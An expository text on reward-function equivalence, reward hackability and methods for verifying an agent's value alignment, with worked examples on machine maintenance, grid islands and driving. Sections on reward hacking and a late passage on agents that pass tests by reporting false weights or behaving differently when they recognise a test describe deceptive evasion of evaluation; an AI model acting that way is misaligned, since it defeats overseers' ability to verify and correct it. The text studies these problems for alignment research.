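An agent's learning method also usually depends only on differences within a situation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that estimate long-run values from experience. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with each estimate raised by the potential of its situation. Given the same experiences, the two make the same updates. They also choose actions the same way if their choices depend only on differences between estimates in the same situation, which Wiewiora found to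 be true of almost all policies in reinforcement learning. An agent that accepts any action worth at least 4 is an exception, because it would keep a good machine before shaping and refuse to keep it afterwards.

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes a method that learns scores for actions from an expert's demonstrations. It shows that the scores put the actions in each situation in exactly the right order, but differ from the true long-run values by an unknown amount for each situation. This is harmless if the agent takes the action with the best score, because the amount is the same for every action in that situation. But if someone uses the scores as rewards, the agent adds them up over time, and the unknown amounts can change its choices. For example, suppose we add 1 to the rewards for both actions with a worn machine. The immediate gap between the actions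 is the same, but keeping the worn machine forever is now worth 12 and replacing it is worth about 10.97, so the agent stops replacing worn machines.

### When two rewards order every policy alike

A third harmless change is redistribution, which moves reward between the situations that may follow an action while keeping the expected reward for that action the same. The agent that earned 2 for a machine that stayed good and 0 for one that wore out is an example. Redistribution can also change the reward for impossible transitions by any amount. It doesn't change any long-run values, because they depend only on expected rewards.

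Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping with the agent's discount factor, and redistribution.

The proof describes a policy by its visit counts. Each pair of situation and action has a count, which is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that situation, discounted in the same way as rewards. A policy that replaces a good machine every period has a count of 10 for that pair and 0 for the other three. A policy's value is the sum of each count times the expected reward for that pair, here 10 × (−0.5) = −5, so value is a linear function of the counts. Across all policies, the counts fill a solid region, and two linear functions that rank all points in a solid region the same way can differ only by a positive scale and a shift.

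We still need to find every change in expected rewards that leaves all policy values the same. With S situations and A actions, the counts can vary in S(A − 1) independent directions. Their discounted total is fixed and nonzero, so there are exactly S − 1 independent changes of this kind. Potential shaping whose average potential over the starting situations is zero provides S − 1 independent changes, so it accounts for all of them. Shaping with a nonzero average shifts every policy's value by the same constant.

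In terms of advantages, the theorem is that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when their tables of advantages are proportional. This follows because, if the potential is V under the best policy, the shaped reward for each pair averages its advantage. If an owner gave the agent rewards of 0, −1.03, −0.23 and 0 for the four pairs in the table, the agent would order every policy as the owner does. Proportional advantages also put the actions in each situation in the same order, so agreement on all policies implies agreement on actions. The agent that got the maintenance contract wrong had its zeros in the right places, but its other two advantages were −0.2 and −1 instead of −1.03 and −0.23.

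Agreement on policies allows rewards to differ by redistribution, but agreement on utility does not. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive scaling correspond exactly to shifting and rescaling trajectory totals. Shaping and scaling remain harmless if the environment's behavior changes, but redistribution does not, because the expected reward depends on the probability of each next state.

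Suppose the machine moves to a rougher factory, where keeping a good machine wears it out nine times in ten. The owner still gets 1 for keeping it, but the agent, which gets 2 if the machine stays good and 0 if it wears out, now gets an average of 0.2. For the owner, a worn machine is worth 2.46 with replacement and 2 if nobody ever replaces it. For the agent, the values are 1.3 and 2, so it leaves the worn machine in place. No comparison of actions or policies in the old factory could have told the two rewards apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove the much stronger result that wherever the new probabilities differ from the old, redistribution in the old environment can produce any expected reward in the new one. This can't happen if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, because there is then nothing to redistribute.

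### The same behaviour from different rewards

If two reward functions agree only on the best actions, a change of environment can reveal differences between them even when no one has redistributed any reward. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When every move goes where the agent intends, the two have the same best policy, so someone who trained an agent on each and watched them both would see the same route and could conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

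On a slippery grid, where a move may go in the wrong direction, the best policies differ. Under Cliff, the agent should leave the middle row and walk along the top, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall, which carries a penalty of 4. Ignoring later steps, this detour is worthwhile once the total chance of a fall exceeds one quarter. On the dry grid that chance was zero, so the penalty for falling did not affect the route and the observer could not learn it.

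Two other rewards on the same grid, Sparse and Dense, look quite different when drawn but have the same best policies. Dense is only a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so this holds on the dry grid, the slippery one and any other grid with the same discount factor. A useful distance between rewards has to disregard rescaling and shaping while still separating Path from Cliff.

### Rewards that never disagree

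Requiring the same order for all policies seems excessive if the user doesn't mind some ties. Someone who wants the kitchen and the bedroom cleaned might accept a reward that treats the two rooms as equal, as long as it never puts a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this looser standard. It calls two rewards hackable if one policy is strictly better than another under the first reward but strictly worse under the second. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable.

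Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the user. If the robot gets 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable over all eight sets of rooms it could clean. If it gets a reward only for the attic, they are hackable, because it earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the user. Rounding can also be safe or unsafe. A reward of 1 for every room is unhackable if the user values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, though they are worth only 2.5 to the user.

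These simplifications are no longer safe once the robot may act at random. For example, the robot with no reward for the kitchen could always clean only the kitchen, or it could clean only the attic in 40% of cases and otherwise do nothing. Under its reward, these policies are worth 0 and 0.4, but the user values them at 1 and 0.4, so the robot and the user rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable over all policies, either they order all policies alike or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is short for policies that can depend on the past. Unhackable rewards must share a best policy, since otherwise switching from one reward's best policy to the other's would lower the first reward and raise the second. They must share a worst policy for the same reason. If neither reward gives every policy the same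 value, both can be rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If some other policy then gets 0.8 under one reward and 0.4 under the other, we can compare it with a policy that flips a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise. This mixed policy gets 0.6 under both rewards, so it is worse than the other policy under the first reward and better under the second, which makes the rewards hackable. The same argument works for any difference in scores, so unhackable rewards must give every policy the same score after rescaling and therefore order all policies alike.

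An agent can rank individual actions as its user would and still disagree with the user about gambles between them. Suppose the user values actions A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, and the agent values them at 10, 4 and 0. Both rank the actions A, B, C. But choosing A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise is worth 6 to each of them, so the user prefers B to this gamble and the agent prefers the gamble to B.

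The result still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of all almost deterministic policies, because both sets contain a solid region of policies. Finite sets of policies can allow rewards that are unhackable without being equivalent. According to the original theorem, such a reward exists whenever two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along the line, so it can't give different visit counts the same value without giving all of them the same value.

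Together with the policy-ordering theorem, this means that an informative reward that never contradicts the user's reward across the full range of policies must be the user's reward, up to scaling, shaping and redistribution. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a disagreement about any two policies, even if no training process would ever reach them, and it doesn't account for how much the user would lose. They note that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition based on comparison with an existing base policy, such as typical human driving. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs only when an agent optimised for its own reward does worse than the base policy by the true reward.

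Brown and colleagues' test instead tolerates a limited loss in each situation. The agent with values 10, 4 and 0 has a hackable reward, but it passes this test with zero tolerance as long as A, B and C are all available, because it always picks A. An agent whose reward is the same for everything can never contradict the user, so its reward is unhackable, but it may pick C and lose the user 10.

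## Testing an agent with a small set of questions

If an agent always carries out the best policy under its own reward, it can serve its user perfectly even if the two agree only on the best actions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues look for the shortest set of questions that can establish this. Written as a formula, their limit on the user's loss is

V*(s) − V_agent(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

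Here V*(s) is the best value achievable from state s onward, and V_agent(s) is the value the agent's policy achieves from s, both measured by the user's reward. The agent that never replaces a worn machine falls short of the best value by 1.89 starting from a good machine and by 2.31 starting from a worn one, so it is aligned at a tolerance of 2.5 but not at 2.

The tester also sets limits on how often the test may pass a misaligned agent or fail an aligned one, and asks as few questions as those limits allow.

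### From best actions to inequalities

The exact test, for a tolerance of zero, assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it maximises its own reward perfectly. It also assumes that the user's reward and the agent's are weighted sums of the same features. For the machine, three features are enough: keeping a good machine, keeping a worn one, and replacing either. The owner's weights are w = (1, 0.2, −0.5), in that order.

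Let Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted count of each feature if the agent takes action a in situation s and the user's best policy takes over from there. The user's long-run value is then Q(s,a) = w·Φ(s,a), which multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results. If a is a best action in s and b is not, then

w·[Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)] > 0.

The agent has its own weights w′, and the tester checks whether they satisfy the same inequality. The weights that satisfy it form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. Each combination of a situation, a best action and a worse action gives one half-space. The tester stacks the differences in counts as the rows of a table Δ, and the agent passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive.

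Starting from a good machine, the owner's best policy has discounted counts of 6.90, 0 and 3.10. Replacing the good machine first changes them to 6.21, 0 and 3.79. The difference is the first row below, and the same calculation for a worn machine gives the second:

| Comparison | Keep good | Keep worn | Replace | Owner's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine: keep over replace | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 1.03 | 1.52 |
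| Worn machine: replace over keep | 0.62 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.03 |

The owner's totals are the earlier advantages with their signs reversed. The agent in the last column has a negative weight for replacing (−1.2), as the negative entry shows.

When the user has a single best action in every situation, passing guarantees that a rational agent follows the user's best policy. If every entry is positive, an agent following that policy would lower its own total by departing from it for one step in any situation. A policy that no one-step departure can improve is optimal, and this one is the only optimal policy because every such departure makes the total strictly lower.

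Brown and Niekum (2018) used similar inequalities in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to choose examples for teaching a reward. Their inequalities allow a total of zero, but a test must exclude it, because an agent whose weights are all zero would otherwise satisfy every inequality and could still choose any action.

### What to ask

Five kinds of question can provide the tester with information about the agent:

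| The tester asks for | An answer provides | Questions needed for an exact test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature weights | All of w′ | 1 |
| The reward for a step | One equation for w′ | At most one per feature |
| Long-run values | One reward from several values | At most d + 1 per feature |
| A preference between two trajectories | One inequality for w′ | One per half-space that the others don't imply, if suitable trajectories exist |
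| An action | The agent's choice in one situation | One per situation |

Here d is the largest number of situations that can follow a single action. The long-run value Q(s,a) is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of what follows, so the tester can find the reward by subtracting that discounted value. For the machine, the tester needs Q for one step of each kind and V for both situations, five values in all.

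In the first three rows, the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of situations. The simulated freeway car had 614,400 situation-action pairs in its coarse description, but if its reward were a weighted sum of ten features, a tester could recover the weights from ten well-chosen rewards. The calculation of Δ still covers every situation, but a computer can do that without asking the agent or the user anything.

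Action questions don't allow this shortcut, because a set that leaves out even one situation can't rule out an agent with zero weights. Such an agent is indifferent between all actions, so it can answer every question correctly and then choose the worst action in a situation the tester skipped.

Even an agent with definite preferences reveals little about its weights when it chooses an action. If it chooses a over b, then a followed by its own later behaviour is worth at least as much to it as b followed by its own later behaviour. The tester can calculate feature counts for the user's later behaviour but doesn't know the agent's. A preference question fully specifies both trajectories, so the tester knows exactly which feature counts the agent is comparing.

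### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate preference questions with a grid that represents an island. The user's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for land and −50 for water, and two questions are enough to test an agent. A smaller island with the same weights shows how so few questions can be enough. It has two land cells in a row leading to the goal, with a water cell below each. The agent can try to move in four directions, and it stays put if there is no cell in that direction. The discount factor is 0.9, and the trip ends at the goal.

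Each of the four cells has one best move and three worse ones, so Δ has 12 rows. Ten of these follow from the other two, which correspond to these questions:

- On the land cell beside the goal, would the agent rather step onto the goal now or wait one step first? Going now is better if a tenth of the goal's weight exceeds the weight of land. For the user, this is 5 against −1.
- In the water cell farther from the goal, would the agent rather come ashore and walk, or swim alongside the land and come ashore later? Both routes take three steps and differ in one cell, so the answer shows whether land has a higher weight than water.

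An agent with weights of 10, 2 and −50 fails the first question. It would stay on land forever, since a reward of 2 per step adds up to 20 and the goal is worth only 10. An agent with weights of 1, −1 and −2 passes both. Its weights aren't a multiple of the user's, but it takes the best route from every cell.

### Ties

The test can fail an agent that always acts well. Suppose a user is indifferent between actions a₁ and a₂, valuing each at 10, and dislikes b, valuing it at 0. The agent values a₁ at 10, b at 5 and a₂ at 0. It always takes a₁, so the user never loses anything. Δ has a row for a₂ over b because a₂ is one of the user's best actions and b is not. The agent fails the test because its entry in that row is −5.

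Passing is therefore sufficient for exact alignment but not necessary. The user's tie causes the problem. If the user has one best action in every situation and it is also the agent's only best action, every entry is positive and the agent passes.

Ties can also cause the opposite error if the tester calculates the counts from only one of the user's best policies. Suppose road A is worth 5 to the user, and road B leads to a fork with two exits worth 0 each. The agent values road A at 5, the first exit at 0, and the second exit at 10. If the tester's policy takes the first exit, the row for A over B is 5 − 0, so the agent passes. It then takes road B to the second exit, and the user gets 0 instead of 5. Adding rows for all of the user's best policies fixes this, because the row for the policy that takes the second exit is 5 − 10, so the agent fails.

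### Tests that need only actions

A tester can often see an agent's actions but not its weights or values. Brown and colleagues propose three heuristics for testing such black-box agents. Each heuristic selects a set of situations, and the agent passes if its action in every one is the best, or tied for best, by the user's ranking. An exactly aligned agent always passes, so at zero tolerance the only possible errors are misaligned agents that also pass.

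The first heuristic uses the half-spaces, which together enclose a region of acceptable weights called the aligned reward polytope. The tester removes the redundant half-spaces and asks the agent for an action in each situation that produced one of the rest. On the small island, those situations are the land cell beside the goal and the farther water cell. This keeps the test short, but the tester relies on counts that assume the user's later behaviour.

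Another heuristic uses Brown and Niekum's teaching sets, which aim to convey everything the user's best policy reveals about the reward in the fewest demonstrations. Each demonstration covers some of the half-spaces, so this is a set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together include every item. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most half-spaces still uncovered. A tester can then ask the agent what it would do at each step of the chosen demonstrations.

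How much a demonstration reveals depends heavily on where it starts. In a six-cell grid from Brown and Niekum, a demonstration from one starting cell does not rule out that grey cells are no worse than white ones. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the best route goes around a grey cell, is as informative as the entire policy. The starting cell also matters on the small island. An agent with weights of 50, −1 and 0 walks straight to the goal from either land cell, although it prefers water to land. From the farther water cell, it swims alongside the land, which leaves the user 44.1 worse off. One demonstration from that cell covers both half-spaces.

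The remaining heuristic is to ask about critical states, where the choice of action matters most. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as critical if the best action's long-run value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold t. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without much effect, but it has to brake if the vehicle in front brakes hard.

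A high threshold makes the test shorter but can miss a small mistake that the agent repeats. For the owner, the best action is better than the average by 0.52 when the machine is good and by 0.12 when it is worn. With a threshold of 0.3, only the good machine is critical. The agent that never replaces anything keeps the good machine, which is correct, so it passes. But starting with a worn machine, it loses the owner 2.31 in total by repeating a mistake that loses only 0.23 each time.

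Huang and colleagues use critical situations for a different purpose, to show a person what the agent does in them. The agent's own values determine which situations are critical, so if a car doesn't treat red lights as critical, the person has to notice that they are missing. In Brown and colleagues' test, the user's values select the situations, so the tester asks about red lights directly.

Two user studies suggest that people can learn from such a selection, though not reliably. In the first, 72 people judged an agent playing Pong. People who saw it make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less than people who saw only correct moves. Leaving out a critical state, or including an unimportant one, didn't significantly reduce trust. Almost half of the people who saw the agent handle critical states correctly still took control from it in a similar state.

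The second study compared two driving policies, one that crashed once per 700 time steps and one that crashed once per 640. The worse policy failed in some simple traffic scenarios that the better one could handle. The 60 participants saw either ten critical states for each policy, a minute of driving, or randomly chosen situations. Only those who saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. They also gave the worse policy lower trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

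In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) repeated Brown and colleagues' gridworld experiments with code written from scratch. They also added rewards that are not linear in the features and a larger set of actions. The exact tests and the heuristics were again highly accurate, with few errors of either kind, and needed few questions. This is good evidence that the methods work as described on small grids, where a computer can find the user's best action in every situation. They did not test driving, where the original results were more mixed.

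### When the user has no written reward

A tester can't calculate Δ if the user's values exist only in the user's head. Brown and colleagues instead build the test from the user's preferences between pairs of trajectories. They remove pairs where the preference is too slight or uncertain to be useful, and pairs where it follows from the user's other preferences. To pass, the agent must prefer the same trajectory as the user in each remaining pair.

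They tried this in a driving simulator with continuous positions and speeds. With a simulated user, the best tests classified every agent correctly, including one test with only six questions. In a pilot with human preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

A simulated user has an exact reward in terms of the simulator's features, so its answers fit the assumptions. A person may care about something the features leave out, or answer the same question differently on another day. If a wrong answer from the user ends up in the test, an aligned agent fails for disagreeing with it. The drop to 72% suggests that getting correct answers from the user may be harder than keeping the test short, though a pilot can't separate the possible causes.

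The choice of pairs also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly different kinds of feedback narrow down a reward. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations rule out the most rewards, because each one implies many inequalities and a comparison implies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points.

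In the lava-filled grids, touching lava had by far the largest penalty, but randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Most comparisons therefore revealed little about that penalty. Emergency stops revealed more, because people stop an agent when it is about to enter the lava. A tester who can ask only six questions should choose pairs that differ in what the user cares about most.

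### Passing in more than one environment

The agent with weights of 1, −1 and −2 passed the test on the small island. Suppose it moves to an island where it can reach the goal by crossing one water cell or by walking over three land cells. Swimming is worth −0.99 to the agent and walking −1.78, so it swims. But to the user, swimming is worth −4.5 and walking 30.4. The two questions from the first island didn't have to test how much worse water was than land, because water never offered a shortcut there.

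Larian and colleagues prove that this problem can persist however many questions the tester asks. Each comparison in an environment depends on the difference in feature counts between two trajectories possible there. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of those in the first can produce, then some wrong set of weights gives the right answer to every question in the first environment and a wrong answer in the second. On an island with no water, for example, the tester cannot learn anything about the weight of water by comparing routes. An agent with weights of 50, −1 and 50 would pass every test there but head for the sea in another environment.

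A tester who can design environments freely can avoid the problem. Brown and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite set of others. In each of the two, the tester sees what the agent does in every situation.

The holiday lottery shows how two test environments can be enough. The traveller's utility is 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, and we can treat these as rewards for each day spent there. In both environments, the agent chooses between staying in Bangkok forever and a lottery that sends it to either Cardiff or Amsterdam forever. It should stay in Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 70% and take the lottery when the chance is 80%. An agent with strict preferences that gets both right must value Bangkok between 0.7 and 0.8 on the same scale. The booking agent that values Bangkok at 0.25 takes the lottery both times,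 so it fails the 70% test.

With more cities, the same two environments can offer a suitable lottery in each city. If the agent passes, each of its rewards, after rescaling, is within 0.05 of the user's. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value it assigns to any policy is then off by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The agent might overvalue the policy it picks by 0.5 and undervalue the user's best policy by 0.5, so the user loses at most 1 out of a possible 10 in any environment with these cities.

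This guarantee doesn't depend on the streets, distances or traffic of any particular place. But the tester must offer the agent choices such as staying in one situation forever, and the agent must understand the odds. This might be possible in a simulator for a program that plans with whatever model it receives, but a car that learned to drive on real roads may have no sensible response to such a choice.

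Larian and colleagues choose from a set of existing environments instead. Their algorithm first selects environments that together allow every available inequality, then selects feedback within them. They tested it in two domains, plain grids and grids with lava. In each, they generated 50 grids with the same reward and different layouts, and held out ten for evaluation. With demonstrations, the algorithm needed on average 4.3 environments in the plain domain and 5.5 in the lava domain. The learned rewards caused no regret on the held-out plain grids and almost none on the held-out lava grids. The same amount of feedback spread at random left substantially more regret.

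These experiments concern teaching, which Larian and colleagues describe as complementary to the earlier work on testing. The chosen environments should also work for testing, since an agent that satisfies all their inequalities also satisfies those from the rest of the set. But the teacher in these experiments knows the true reward and makes no mistakes, and the held-out grids come from the same generator as the others.

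### Rational agents, shared features and honest answers

The exact test checks an agent's reward weights and assumes that the agent can work out how to act on them. On the simulated freeway, the program without a driving plan would have passed because it had the same reward as the program with one, but it still drove worse after 250,000 iterations.

The agent with the maintenance contract would also pass, because its best actions match the owner's, even though it left the owner 8.45 worse off when it couldn't follow its best policy. So a tester who expects an agent to fall short of its best policy also needs evidence about how the agent ranks the other policies.

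Shared features are a more demanding assumption, because an agent that learned its reward from data may have found features that nobody intended. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never show a dog alone. The car may learn to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for either pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All these rewards fit the data, so a test drawn from the same streets wouldn't distinguish them.

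Their method, REVEALE, has the agent explain its reward in a familiar situation. For a dog with its owner, the car might attribute 0.5 of its reward to the combination of pedestrian and dog and only 0.15 to the dog. A critic, who can be a person, can then see that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even if no one has tested that case. If the critic rejects the explanation, the agent offers another, based on a different reward that also fits the data. The critic's choice between the two explanations corrects what the agent has learned.

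For a linear reward, one correct explanation can be enough, because it lists how much the reward changes with each feature, and those numbers are the weights. This is the same as the exact test's single question about the weights, except that the user answers it. When the critic can only say which of two random explanations is better, each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so seven answers eliminate about 99% of them. In five small test domains, REVEALE predicted preferences in new situations more accurately than methods that learned from ranked trajectories alone.

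Choosing features is even harder when these ideas are applied to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) represents a language model's objective as a weighted sum of fixed features. It infers a distribution over possible objectives and narrows that distribution with further evidence. The paper warns that weak features can hide the structure of a task, and it evaluates its results using a classifier in place of the true objective.

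Without such structure, a short test may not exist. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) considers an auditor who must identify which of M candidate policies an agent follows. In its hardest example, the policies differ only behind hidden branches, and n questions identify the right one with probability at most (n + 1)/M. With 1,024 candidates, a 90% chance of identifying the policy requires at least 921 questions. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a long test necessary. A ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify the agent's route by following it for 18 moves.

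Brown and colleagues can use short tests because a few weights determine what a rational agent does in every situation, so an answer about one situation also gives information about others. This no longer holds if the agent's program contains a hidden branch. For example, if a car has a special rule for one junction, a tester can discover it only by asking about that junction or inspecting the program.

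An agent can also pass by giving false answers. The one-question test is especially easy to cheat, since an agent that knows the user's weights can report them as its own. Watching the agent's actions instead doesn't solve this if the agent can recognise a test and behave differently during it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a finite behavioural test can't establish alignment in that case.

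## Scoring how far two rankings agree

Someone who is still writing an agent's reward needs more than a pass or a fail, because after changing a weight they want to know whether the new ranking is closer to the user's. A score can help with that, although a few well-chosen comparisons are often enough to find the worst mistakes.

### Checks with a yes-or-no answer

Brad Knox and James MacGlashan published checks of this kind in 2024. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes one for self-driving cars, which compares two trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. People prefer the parked car. But if the reward is 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes gets 3, while the parked car gets 0. Of nine published driving rewards that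 allow this comparison, seven give the trajectory that crashes the higher total.

A reward can pass this check and still lead an agent to take far too much risk. Suppose a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. With a crash risk of q, driving is worth 10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q, so the car sets off whenever the risk is below one in six. Knox converts break-even risks like this one into kilometres per collision and compares them with the records of American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One published reward, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, gives 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty per step, waiting is better only when the risk of a collision is above one in eleven.

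Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use such hypothetical comparisons to set the weights of a reward, choosing each question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. No later answer can contradict an earlier one. This keeps the number of questions low, but it also means the method can't detect a user's mistake.

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but two rewards that both fail may be very different. Measuring the difference takes more comparisons and a way to add them up.

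### Kendall's tau

The usual way to score agreement is to compare how the two rankings order each pair of items. Let P be the number of pairs they put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is (P − Q)/(P + Q). It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. A tau of 0 means that the rankings agree on half of the pairs, and 0.5 means that they agree on three quarters.

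Kendall's later version, tau-b, allows for ties:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

Here X is the number of pairs tied only in the agent's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the user's. A pair tied in both counts towards neither, as the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, makes explicit. Some examples with three actions:

| User's values for A, B, C | Agent's values | P | Q | X | Y | Tau-b |
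|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 10, 10, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 10, 8, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | undefined |

The agent in the second row loses points for preferring one of two actions, even though the user doesn't mind which it picks. In the third row the rankings are the same, ties included, so the score is 1. The original version, tau-a, divides by all three pairs and would give 0.67. Tau-a and tau-b are equal when there are no ties, and SciPy uses tau-b by default. The agent in the last row ranks all the actions equally and gets no score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

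### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The early paper *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed applying this idea to rewards and used it to measure misalignment in human-designed rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) developed the theory and tested the resulting score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, with practitioners.

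The inputs are a reward, a discount factor and a user's ranking. The user can rank single trajectories or lotteries over them, and doesn't have to compare every pair. For each pair the user did compare, a program calculates the expected discounted total reward of each member and notes which is higher. It then computes tau-b between the user's preferences and the ordering by total reward. Nobody has to write down the user's true reward or train an agent.

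Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with the successful drive worth 10, the parked car worth 0 and the crash worth −50. They add a lottery with a 90% chance of the successful drive and a 10% chance of the crash. The lottery's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks the outcomes as success, lottery, parked, crash. A person would probably rather stay parked than take the lottery, so their order is success, parked, lottery, crash. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

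Lowering the reward for a crash to −100 makes the lottery worth −1 and raises the score to 1. But the car would still drive at a crash risk of 5%, because driving would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A user who would stay parked at that risk disagrees with the reward, but none of the six pairs shows this.

The discount factor alone can change the order. Knox points out that with a factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward keeps only 1% of its value after 46 seconds. A crash that far into a drive counts as −0.5 instead of −50, so a little early progress is enough to rank crashing above staying parked.

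### What leaves the score unchanged

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for trajectories that go on forever, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it at every step doesn't change the coefficient. Adding a constant β adds the same amount, β/(1 − γ), to every trajectory's discounted total, so the ranking stays the same.

The amount that potential shaping subtracts from a trajectory's total depends on the starting situation. Both members of a pair must therefore also start in the same situation or, if the start is random, have the same starting distribution. Different pairs can start in different situations.

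In the example of the good or worn machine, where the starting distributions differ, shaping lowered the value of starting with a good machine from 5.34 to 3.34, below the 4.31 for a worn one. An owner who prefers to start with the good machine therefore agrees with the original reward but not the shaped one. A designer can cause the same reversal in any pair with different starting distributions by putting a high enough potential on the situations where the preferred member is more likely to start, which lowers its total below the other's.

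People can't watch endless trajectories, and these results don't fully carry over to the short clips they can watch. Suppose every step before a goal has a reward of −1, so a short trip beats a long one. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the long trip better. Shaping also leaves a term that depends on where a clip ends, so it can reverse the order of two clips that start in the same place and end in different ones.

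In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compare clips of different lengths by their average reward per step instead of their total. This can change the order. For example, ten steps with a reward of 1 each have a higher total than four steps with a reward of 2 each, but a lower average. They use the coefficient to decide which of many reward functions written by a language model are worth training a racing agent on. The preferences come from a second AI model that compares earlier agents, so a high score means agreement with that model, and not necessarily with the user.

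Redistribution can also lower a score based on single trajectories, since it changes the trajectories' totals without changing the value of any policy. Ranking the distributions of trajectories that policies produce avoids this problem.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Rewards for this world are hard to write. Knox reports that in an earlier study 83% of experts ranked the situations by desirability, and 53% submitted rewards whose best policies did badly when food and water were far apart. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which can be enough to keep an agent beside the water when the food is 15 steps away.

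In the new study, eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and repeatedly chose between two rewards. Each participant worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with each reward's coefficient added, and with the coefficient plus a plot comparing the rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other. In one pair, the rewards differed in only one of their four numbers, which was 0 in the first reward and 1.5 in the second. Agents trained on the first averaged about 32 steps without hunger, and those trained on the second averaged about 1.

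Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. Without the coefficient, six of the eleven did no better than chance. Participants also rated the task as less work when they had the coefficient. They finished sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and does not count the time needed to rank the trajectories.

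The researchers ranked these trajectories by the number of steps without hunger instead of asking an expert to rank them. They judged the trained agents by the same metric, so the ranking contained no errors and reflected only what the metric measures. Participants could simply pick the reward with the higher coefficient, so the 93% mostly shows how well the coefficient predicts training results when the ranking is perfect.

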